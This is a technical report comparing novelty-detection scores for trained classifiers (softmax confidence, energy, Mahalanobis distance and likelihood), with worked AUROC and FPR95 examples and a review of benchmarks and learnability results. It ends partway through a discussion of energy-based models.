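# Choosing a score function for novelty detection: energy scores, Mahalanobis distance and likelihood-based scores compared

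## What a novelty score is and how it is judged

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. It is needed because a classifier assigns one of its known labels to every input. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, sorts small photographs into ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. If a user submits a photograph of an apple, the network still outputs one of those ten labels, often with a high probability. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network that gave a picture of a house number a probability of 0.99 for its top class, compared with 1.0 for an image from CIFAR-10.

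In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the classifier's training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution, and in most benchmarks they belong to a class absent from the training set. A novelty score is a number computed for each input that should be higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs.

Several neighbouring fields study much the same problem under other names. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish them by how the training and test data are set up. In the strict sense, novelty detection treats all the training data as a single normal class. Open-set recognition trains on some classes of a dataset and tests on all of them, and anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples hidden in the training data. They acknowledge that researchers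 use the names interchangeably, and this report uses "novelty" in the loose sense of anything unlike the training data.

### From the last layers of a network to a detector

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers, its activations. The activations of the layer just before the output are the features. They are the network's final summary of the input, and there can be many of them: 1,024 in one of the image models that Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examine. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the features for each class, adds a constant, and so produces one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of a classifier with $K$ classes into probabilities:

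$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so a classifier with ten classes has to spread all its probability over those ten, whatever the input. The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits. If nine of ten logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the top class gets a probability of 69%, and raising the tenth logit to 6 increases that probability to 98%.

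Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed many confident errors to this exponential. When they fed random noise to a network that classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, its average top probability was 91%. That figure is worthless as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. But a randomly chosen real digit still got a higher top probability than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. A score can therefore be badly wrong as a probability and still be useful for detection, which depends only on how the scores rank the inputs.

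A detector needs a threshold $\tau$ to turn a ranking of inputs into decisions. It computes the score $s(x)$ of an input $x$, accepts the input if $s(x)$ is at least $\tau$, and flags it otherwise. What happens after a flag depends on the application; Müller and Hein mention calling in a human, moving to a safe state and declining to predict. A higher $\tau$ flags more unfamiliar inputs but also more familiar ones. Builders usually set $\tau$ from ID data alone because they seldom know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will appear. Changing $\tau$ cannot fix a poor score because it doesn't change how the inputs are ranked.

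In this report, a higher score means a more familiar input. Papers differ on this convention, so readers comparing them have to check the sign. Energy is low for familiar inputs, so Liu and colleagues negate it before applying a threshold, and Müller and Hein do the same with the Mahalanobis distance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, uses the opposite convention and defines the score as a degree of "OOD-ness".

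Scores draw on three kinds of information. Output-based scores, such as softmax confidence (the largest class probability) and the energy score, need only the logits. Feature-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far the input's features lie from those of the training classes. Likelihood-based scores use the probability density that a separate generative model, trained to represent the inputs rather than their labels, assigns to the input. Some methods combine logits and features.

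### A short history

The density approach is the oldest of these. Bishop's 1994 paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, addressed the difficulty of demonstrating that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine industrial use. Bishop saw novel inputs as an important source of error and proposed fitting a density model to the classifier's inputs, then rejecting any new input whose density was too low. The paper tested a numerical measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines.

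Bishop's rule is intuitive, but it failed on images when researchers applied it with deep generative models. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using a Test for Typicality* that a model trained on CIFAR-10 can give pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images. In that case, the rule would let all of the house numbers through to the classifier.

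In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline that needs no second model. They tested it on images, text and speech, and expected later work to beat it. Two of the best-known attempts are post-hoc scores, which apply to an already trained classifier without changing it. Lee, Lee and colleagues introduced the score based on Mahalanobis distance in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They used the classifier's features instead of its outputs because softmax confidence can be high for any input far from the boundary between two classes, including an input that resembles neither. In 2020, Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score, which is computed from the logits and keeps information about their overall size that the softmax discards.

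Researchers have favoured post-hoc scores for practical reasons. Müller and Hein observe that the strongest classifiers start from models pretrained on very large datasets, some of which are not public, so changing the training is usually impossible.

### The datasets

Experiments on these scores repeatedly use the same few datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, with ten classes in CIFAR-10 and a hundred in CIFAR-100. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers taken from the street. ImageNet is much larger, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Textures has 5,640 images of real-world textures in 47 categories, according to *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023). iNaturalist contains images of finely distinguished biological species. For tests against ImageNet, researchers use 10,000 iNaturalist images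 from 110 plant classes, which were chosen by hand because ImageNet lacks them, according to *OpenCIL* (2024).

Whether a dataset is OOD depends on which dataset the classifier was trained on. SVHN usually serves as the unfamiliar data for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but Lee and colleagues also train classifiers on SVHN and use CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. A result is specific to the pair of datasets and the network that produced the features and logits.

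### AUROC and FPR95, with a worked example

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, a detector that accepts everything is right nearly all the time if unfamiliar inputs are rare. They adopted the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. A score that separates the two perfectly has an AUROC of 100%, and a score that carries no information has an AUROC of 50%.

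The second common measure, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95), uses a fixed threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as the probability that the detector accepts an OOD input when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so a lower FPR95 is better.

Both are easy to work out by hand on a small example. The table gives two invented scores for the same fifteen inputs, ten ID and five OOD. Each score ranks the inputs from 1 (least familiar) to 15 (most familiar).

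| | Ten ID inputs | Five OOD inputs | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 2, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 92% | 80% |
| Score B | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 | 76% | 40% |

The AUROC is the share of the 50 possible pairs of one ID and one OOD input in which the ID input has the higher value. Under score A, nine of the ID inputs score higher than all five OOD inputs, which gives 45 pairs. The tenth, at 2, scores higher than only the OOD input at 1, so the AUROC is 46 of 50, or 92%. Under score B, the four ID inputs at 12 or above score higher than all five OOD inputs (20 pairs), and the other six score higher than only the lowest three (18 pairs), so the AUROC is 38 of 50, or 76%.

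FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the highest threshold that still accepts at least 95% of the ID inputs. Here the threshold has to accept all ten ID inputs, since nine would be only 90%, so it equals the lowest ID value. For score A that value is 2, and four of the five OOD inputs lie above it, so FPR95 is 80%. For score B it is 4, and only the two OOD inputs at 10 and 11 lie above it, so FPR95 is 40%.

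So score A is clearly better on AUROC, and score B is clearly better on FPR95. Score A ranks one familiar input near the very bottom, which puts 4 of the 50 pairs in the wrong order. But FPR95 requires the detector to accept that input, so the threshold has to drop low enough to let in most of the OOD inputs as well. Score B ranks two OOD inputs high among the familiar ones. This puts 12 pairs in the wrong order, but at the chosen threshold the two inputs count as two wrong acceptances however high they rank. AUROC averages over the whole ordering, while FPR95 depends on where the lowest-scoring familiar inputs lie. If a user of score A could tolerate rejecting one familiar input in ten, the threshold would rise to 7 and no OOD input would pass.

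Even with thousands of test images, when the threshold no longer depends on a single input, FPR95 and AUROC can rank two scores differently. Liu and colleagues compared energy with softmax confidence on a CIFAR-10 network. With Textures as the unfamiliar data, energy had the better FPR95 (52.79% against 59.28%) but the worse AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%). The same was true with SVHN, where energy had an FPR95 of 35.59% against 48.49% and an AUROC of 90.96% against 91.89%. Reporting only one measure could therefore make either score look better on these datasets.

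A detector can also have a respectable AUROC but miss more novel inputs than most people would accept. Lee and colleagues used softmax confidence to distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN and measured an AUROC of 89.88%, near the top of the range that Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale labels "good". At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector caught only 32.47% of the SVHN house numbers, which is an FPR95 of about 68%. Liu and colleagues tested softmax confidence on the same pair of datasets with a different network, and their AUROC was two points better while their FPR95 was nineteen points better.

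Hendrycks and Gimpel show that AUROC stays the same whichever group counts as the "positive" class, provided that the sign of the score is switched too, but FPR95 changes. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive instead, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example above, a detector using score A has to reject everything up to 6 to catch all five OOD inputs, and wrongly flags one of the ten ID inputs. With score B, it has to reject everything up to 11 and wrongly flags six. Score A is therefore better on this version of the measure, at 10% against 60%. FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers count the same class as positive.

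It is hard to say how often the choice of measure matters in practice. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, uses the reversed version of FPR95 and finds that the same detector comes out best on it and on AUROC for eight of nine kinds of artificial disturbance. For the ninth, the detector with fewer false alarms had the lower AUROC. The two measures may well usually agree, but anyone deploying a detector will run it at one threshold and needs to know how it behaves there.

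### Near-OOD and far-OOD

The difficulty of the task depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks. Researchers call inputs near-OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they plainly do not. In the first version of the benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differ from the training data only in what they show, while far-OOD images also differ obviously in visual style.

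For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD. Both are subsets of one larger collection of small web images, so their images look alike and differ only in the objects they show. SVHN and Textures are far-OOD because digits and surface patterns have little in common with photographs of animals and vehicles. Zhang and colleagues note that most OOD datasets in the literature are far-OOD, so older results mostly cover the case that should be easier.

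ImageNet has so many classes that dividing datasets by meaning becomes arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted them by how well existing detectors performed on them, which put iNaturalist and Textures in the far-OOD group. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows this grouping. This approach is practical but circular: on ImageNet, far-OOD data is easier to detect because the benchmark's makers put the easier data there. The grouping has also changed between versions of the suite. *OpenCIL*, which follows the first version, lists the same iNaturalist images as near-OOD.

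Even where the grouping does rest on meaning, far-OOD images can be harder for a given score to detect than near-OOD ones, although no person would confuse them with the training data. Zhang and colleagues report that softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 reaches an AUROC of 88.03% for near-OOD and 90.73% for far-OOD data. On CIFAR-100 the order reverses, with 80.27% for near and 77.76% for far, a gap well beyond the variation between their training runs.

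## Deciding what the detector should flag

A builder normally has examples of familiar inputs only, yet the best score depends on what the unfamiliar ones turn out to be.

### The best score depends on the outliers

Suppose that a builder knew both distributions, with density $p_{in}(x)$ for familiar inputs and $p_{out}(x)$ for unfamiliar ones (outliers). The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, then gives the best detector. It orders inputs by the ratio

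$$r(x) = \frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)}$$

and flags those with the largest values. Whatever share of ID inputs the builder is willing to flag by mistake, no other rule catches more outliers. The best familiarity score is therefore $-r(x)$, or anything else that puts inputs in the same order.

Only the denominator, $p_{in}$, can be estimated from the training data, so every score involves an assumption about the distribution of outliers, whether or not its inventors stated one. We can derive this assumption from the score. Multiplying $p_{in}$ by a decreasing function of the score and rescaling the product to integrate to one gives an outlier distribution for which that score is optimal.

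A one-dimensional example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the familiar inputs are numbers drawn from $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

If the outliers are uniform over a wide interval, $p_{out}$ is constant there and $r(x)$ is proportional to $e^{x^2/2}$. Inputs farther from 0 in either direction are more suspicious, which matches what most people mean by an outlier.

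If the outliers come from $N(3,1)$, the ratio is $e^{3x-4.5}$, which rises with $x$. It is about 90 at $x = 3$ and about 0.00000007 at $x = -4$. The best detector therefore treats $-4$ as very familiar, even though fewer than one in 15,000 familiar inputs lies that far from 0. This is correct because outliers fall near $-4$ far less often than familiar inputs do.

If the outliers come from $N(0, 0.01)$, their standard deviation is 0.1 and the ratio is $10e^{-49.5x^2}$. Points at the centre are now the most suspicious. A broken camera that always returned nearly the same average grey frame might produce outliers like these.

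The table gives the AUROC of each of the three rankings against each kind of outlier.

| What the score treats as suspicious | Uniform from −10 to 10 | $N(3,1)$ | $N(0,0.01)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 0 | 92.0% | 96.7% | 6.3% |
| Large $x$ | 50.0% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Closeness to 0 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 93.7% |

Ranking by distance from 0 is a reasonable choice when outliers could fall on either side. For outliers from $N(3,1)$, it comes within two points of the best possible ranking. It does equally well for outliers from $N(-3,1)$, where ranking by large $x$ scores only 1.7%. But it fails completely for outliers at the centre.

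*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to show that a better model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. The familiar inputs come from $N(0,1)$ and the outliers from $N(2,1)$. A density model $N(\mu,1)$ fits the familiar data perfectly at $\mu = 0$, and ranking by its density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving $\mu$ far to the left ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, because the density then falls steadily as $x$ rises, which gives the right ranking for these outliers.

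### When likelihood is the right score

Bishop's 1994 rule of rejecting low-density inputs corresponds to the first row of the table. Bishop showed that this rule gives the best accept-or-reject decision when outliers are uniform. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) extends the argument from a single decision to the whole ranking.

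Their proof starts from the fact that AUROC depends only on the order of the inputs. The ratio $r$ gives the best order, and so does any increasing function of it. One such function is the probability that $x$ is an outlier. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs are outliers, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{out} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{r(x)}}$$

The builder seldom knows $\alpha$, but it changes only the probabilities and never their order. Now take a score that depends on $x$ only through $p_{in}(x)$, as likelihood does. It can match the order of $r$ only if $r(x) = g(p_{in}(x))$ for some function $g$. Multiplying both sides by $p_{in}(x)$ gives

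$$p_{out}(x) = p_{in}(x)\, g(p_{in}(x))$$

so any two inputs with the same familiar density must also have the same outlier density. A constant $p_{out} = c$ satisfies this. The ratio is then $c/p_{in}(x)$, which falls as the likelihood rises, and ranking by likelihood is the same as ranking by $r$.

Uniform outliers are sufficient for this result but not necessary. Likelihood is also optimal if the outliers come from $N(0,4)$, which is centred on the familiar data but more spread out, because the ratio is then $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{3x^2/8}$.

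But "uniform" depends on how one measures the inputs. Brightness values that are evenly spread on a linear scale bunch up on a logarithmic one. A change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, so it changes $p_{in}$ but not $r$. Järve and colleagues give an example in which stretching the axis reverses which of two points has the higher density. Fitting a density model to pixels therefore involves a different assumption about outliers than fitting one to a classifier's features, as Järve and colleagues later do.

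The assumption looks implausible in pixel space, because an image drawn uniformly at random looks like static. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove that ranking images by their exact density is equivalent to ranking them with a classifier that perfectly separates the training distribution from uniform noise. They doubt that such a classifier learns much about photographs of other things by telling photographs from static. If they are right, likelihood could be poor at detecting novel images even when the density model fits perfectly.

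### Choosing the outliers by training on them

A builder who can collect sample outliers can estimate the likelihood ratio directly by training a classifier to distinguish them from in-distribution data. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend likelihood ratios as a principled method rather than a patch for density models.

Several well-known methods use sample outliers in other ways. One gives the classifier an extra "background" class for them. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for outliers. In one version of their energy score method, Liu and colleagues fine-tune the network to give low energy to ID data and high energy to outliers.

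Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each method would compute if training succeeded perfectly. All of them turn out to use the same two quantities, which are the probability $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ that the input is familiar and the ordinary class probabilities $p(k \mid x, \text{in})$ for a familiar input. Fine-tuned energy ranks inputs exactly as $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ does, and so does the output for the background class. Outlier Exposure with $K$ classes combines both quantities:

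$$s(x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\left[\max_k p(k \mid x, \text{in}) - \frac{1}{K}\right] + \frac{1}{K}$$

This score falls if the input resembles the training outliers, and also if the classifier gives no class a clearly higher probability than the others. The theorem for energy covers only the fine-tuned version, because a post-hoc energy score uses a classifier that was not trained on outliers.

The methods did perform alike in experiments. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the outliers. Averaged over seven unfamiliar test sets, FPR95 was 53% for an ordinary classifier's softmax confidence. It was between 15% and 20% for the other four methods: fine-tuned energy, Outlier Exposure, the background class, and a classifier that separated familiar from unfamiliar images and shared its network with the ordinary one.

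The average result does not hold when the unfamiliar images come from the other CIFAR dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, using the background class's output cut FPR95 on SVHN from 48% to 2% but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 60% to 72%. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, it rose from 81% to 94%, which is about as bad as guessing. The network probably learned to tell OpenImages photographs from small CIFAR-style images, so images from the other CIFAR dataset score as familiar. Outlier Exposure, which also uses the classifier's uncertainty, lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 slightly, from 60% to 54%.

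In other experiments too, training outliers helped mainly against things that resembled them. Li and colleagues trained a network on two classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC of softmax confidence from 93.4% to 98.6% on six common test sets for CIFAR-10. On a larger benchmark built from ImageNet and collections of birds, cars and aircraft, ordinary training scored 82.7%, while Outlier Exposure scored 78.9% or 71.5%, depending on the source of the training outliers. Wang and colleagues attribute much of its success on the small benchmarks to overlap between the training and test outliers.

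### A new class, changed conditions or an error

A builder also has to decide which departures from the training data matter. A CIFAR-10 classifier might receive a picture of an apple, a picture of a truck in thick fog, and a clear picture of a cat that it labels "dog". The apple belongs to a new class. The truck belongs to a known class under changed conditions, and its label may well be right. The cat is an ordinary ID input with a wrong label. Someone looking for new classes wants to flag only the apple. Someone who wants to avoid wrong answers needs to flag both the apple and the cat, but has no reason to flag the truck if the classifier labels it correctly.

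Researchers call the arrival of new classes semantic shift and a change of conditions covariate shift. For a self-driving car that has learned to recognise cars by day, Wang and colleagues give the appearance of a bicycle as an example of semantic shift and nightfall as an example of covariate shift. They measured the two separately for classifiers of ImageNet and of bird species. On new classes, softmax confidence and energy tied at an average AUROC of 80.7%. On changed conditions, energy led by 78.1% to 75.5%. Its largest lead, 87.0% to 80.5%, came on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet's classes in paintings, cartoons and other renditions. A benchmark that mixed the two kinds of shift would make energy look better at detecting new classes, although its entire advantage in these tests came from detecting known classes under changed conditions.

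Whether a detector should flag noisy images, or scans from another hospital, depends on the application. Li and colleagues point out that many users would rather have a model that copes with such inputs than one that flags them. Engineers design networks to ignore these changes, so it is awkward to expect the same networks to report them. Outlier Exposure makes the conflict worse. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it reduced the classifier's accuracy under changed conditions by more than 10%.

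Evaluations usually ignore the classifier's errors on ID inputs. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that the standard set-up implicitly assumes the classifier is right about every ID input it accepts. Detectors could therefore mostly be finding errors. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) suspected in *A noisy elephant in the room* that detectors separate outliers from correctly classified inputs but confuse them with misclassified ones.

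In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this on 56 ImageNet classifiers that share one architecture but differ in training. They split the ID test images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and compared each group with the same OOD images. The table shows the average AUROC for three scores. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far an input's features lie from the closest training features. GRAM compares activation statistics from many layers, early to late, with those of the training data.

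| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct ID against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

Low softmax confidence may mean that an input is unfamiliar or merely difficult, and the score gives little help in telling which. GRAM separates outliers from familiar inputs equally well whether the classifier gets those inputs right or wrong, but it can't predict which ones the classifier will get wrong. A builder who wants to catch every wrong answer could reasonably prefer softmax confidence because it also flags difficult familiar inputs, even though this makes it a poor detector of new classes.

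A classifier's accuracy also affects its detector's AUROC, because the overall AUROC is an average of the first two columns, weighted by the shares of correct and misclassified inputs. With the figures for softmax confidence, a classifier that is right 76% of the time would get an AUROC of about 85%, and one that is right 90% of the time would get about 88%, even if the score were no better on either group.

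### Do classifier scores measure novelty at all?

Li and colleagues object to the idea of using a classifier trained only on familiar classes to find unfamiliar inputs. Output-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label to choose, and feature-based scores measure distance from the training data. Neither measures the probability that the input comes from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues collected cases where the difference matters.

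Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier can reasonably give them low confidence even though they are in-distribution. Output-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes that ImageNet lacks, with an AUROC of only about 60%. A classifier can also give high confidence to an out-of-distribution input. The same scores did no better than chance on the striped patterns in Textures.

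A network trained on just three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, because its task didn't require it. Images of dogs therefore fell among the cats in its feature space, and the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the training classes with an AUROC of 53.7%.

Li and colleagues tested how often features lack the information needed to separate ID from OOD images by training an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features from both. They assume that no feature-based score can separate images that the oracle cannot. Even for their largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Features irrelevant to the outliers caused another part of the error. For four ImageNet classifiers, restricting the Mahalanobis distance to directions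 chosen with knowledge of the outliers raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But for one of these classifiers, the directions that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist.

These experiments are convincing, but I-have-seen-only-cats failures such as the dog example are an extreme case.

A network needs few features to separate three classes, and Li and colleagues recommend pretraining over many classes because it generally improves detection. Their oracle is also linear, so a more flexible one might find information it missed. The large models seem to lack mainly information about the outliers, whose density is the numerator of the density ratio. Training on familiar data alone cannot provide that information, and Li and colleagues make the same criticism of density models. They call for methods that estimate the probability of a different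 distribution, which would require stating an assumption about outliers even with a better network.

Krumpl and colleagues' results show that the criticism that scores measure only uncertainty applies much more to softmax confidence than to GRAM. GRAM also uses earlier layers, which may retain information that the final features have lost. Wang and colleagues found that SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10 images produce very different activations in a network's early layers but more similar ones in later layers. Using early layers would not help with the dog example, however. When Wang and colleagues held back some CIFAR-10 classes as the unfamiliar ones, the early activations looked much the same as for familiar classes.

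Some apparent failures come from the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts that existing scores perform worse than an oracle, but traces part of one benchmark's poor results to a class from the training data that was in the OOD set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The correction does not weaken Li and colleagues' case, because they used other data. Still, an AUROC far below 50% is a good reason to check the test set before blaming the score.

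Whether other results count as failures depends on what the detector is meant to flag. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained on Multi-NLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Output-based scores had an FPR95 above 95% on a second dataset, SNLI, which has the same task and the same three labels. Accepting SNLI examples is a mistake if the goal is to detect a change of source, but it may be right if the goal is to avoid wrong answers.

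### What familiar data alone can teach

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) analyses the problem using learning theory. It considers a family of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, and an algorithm that sees only ID data. Detection is learnable for that family if, as the training data grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that any detector of the chosen type could reach, at a rate that holds for every pair. The paper proves that no algorithm can do this for the family of all possible pairs, except in trivial cases.

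The argument turns on the share $\alpha$ of outliers among the test inputs. The error of a fixed detector is

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{error on ID inputs} + \alpha \times \text{error on OOD inputs}$$

which is a straight line when plotted against $\alpha$. An algorithm that never sees outliers cannot adapt to $\alpha$, so it is stuck with one line. But if the two distributions overlap, the best detector does depend on $\alpha$. It should accept inputs in the overlap when outliers are rare and reject them when outliers are common. The lowest achievable error therefore bends as $\alpha$ changes, and one straight line cannot follow it.

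Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, detectors built from fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible images of CIFAR's size, so the guarantee has little practical value. AUROC does not require choosing a threshold, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. The one-dimensional example illustrates the difficulty. We cannot tell from a sample from $N(0,1)$ whether the outliers will gather around 3 or around $-3$, and the best ranking for one case is the worst for the other.

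Detection becomes possible once the builder can narrow down the outliers. Fang and colleagues show that when there are finitely many possible ID distributions, the task is learnable if and only if, for each distribution, a single detector can come close to the best result on both the ID data and every kind of outlier that might accompany it. They expect this condition to be realistic for far-OOD images, which differ from the training data in both content and style, and they advise against hoping for one algorithm that works everywhere.

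Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identify simpler conditions. They confirm that a lack of overlap is not enough, even with no limit on the detector's complexity and with as much data as each distribution requires. A gap of more than some known distance $\tau$ between the outliers and the familiar inputs is enough, and sufficiently smooth densities can take the place of the gap. Their procedure accepts an input only if no outlier distribution compatible with the training data could have produced it. With a known gap, this means accepting everything within $\tau$ of a training example and flagging the rest, much as a nearest-neighbour detector does. The data needed to cover the familiar region this way can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and near-OOD inputs are the least likely to be more than $\tau$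 away from familiar ones.

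## Scoring from the classifier's outputs: softmax confidence, largest logit and energy

The novelty scores that take the least computation reuse the logits a classifier already computes, so they require no second model or stored training data. They were not derived from a distribution of outliers, so the assumptions behind each score are harder to see.

### Three scores from one set of logits

Let $z_1, \dots, z_K$ be the logits and $z_{\max}$ the largest of them. Softmax confidence is $\max_k p_k$, the second score is $z_{\max}$ itself, and the third uses the energy:

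$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The score is $-E(x)$. Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability shows how the three are related:

$$\log \max_k p_k = z_{\max} - \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} = z_{\max} + E(x)$$

For ID inputs, $z_{\max}$ tends to be high and $E(x)$ low, so adding them cancels part of the signal. This is why Liu and colleagues consider softmax confidence a biased score. The identity also shows that negative energy equals the largest logit plus $-\log \max_k p_k$. This last term is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability and equals $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally probable (2.3 for ten classes, 6.9 for a thousand).

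Three invented inputs to a three-class classifier show the differences.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0 |
| (4, −4, −5) | 0.9995 | 4 | 4.0 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0.3333 | 5 | 6.1 |

The first two inputs have the same gaps between their logits and therefore the same softmax probabilities, but their energies are −10 and −4. The classifier gives every class the same probability for the third input, yet energy and the largest logit both rank it as more familiar than the second. Whether this ranking is a mistake depends on what the detector should flag. A photograph of objects from three known classes could well produce three high logits. It is in-distribution, so a novelty detector should accept it, but someone who wants to catch wrong answers would rather flag it.

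Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image with an image of a house number. The softmax confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, and the negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. Both scores correctly rank the CIFAR-10 image higher, so the wider gap in energy is less useful than it looks. Energy can do better than softmax confidence only where the two scores rank images differently.

That happens mostly when an input's second-largest logit is close to its largest. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives an ambiguous but familiar photograph logits of 9 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and about −2.1 for each other class. It gives an unfamiliar object a logit of 5 for one class and about −0.6 for each of the rest. Softmax confidence is 0.73 for the photograph and 0.97 for the unfamiliar object, so it wrongly ranks the object as more familiar. Negative energy is 9.3 for the photograph and 5.0 for the object, which is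 the correct order.

### Why training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$. In terms of energy, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y - E(x)$$

Its derivative with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. A small step of size $\eta$ down this slope therefore raises the correct logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and lowers each other logit by $\eta p_k$. To first order, the energy changes by

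$$\Delta E = -\eta\left(p_y - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2\right)$$

If the correct class already has the highest probability, the bracket cannot be negative, so the energy falls or stays the same. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the energy falls by $0.16\eta$ if the first class is correct and rises by $0.34\eta$ if the second is. Training therefore lowers the energy of most training images once the network classifies most of them correctly. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion less formally, noting that minimizing the loss raises the correct logit, which dominates the sum.

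The calculation assumes that one input's logits can change independently, whereas a real training step changes weights that all inputs share. It also covers only training images. No term in the loss raises the energy of inputs that the network never sees, so a detector relies on training to lower the energy of new inputs of familiar kinds but not of unfamiliar ones.

### Is energy a density?

Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs". If this were true, energy would be a likelihood-based score that needs no generative model.

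The claim rests on energy-based models, which define a probability density from any energy function (as long as the total is finite):

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

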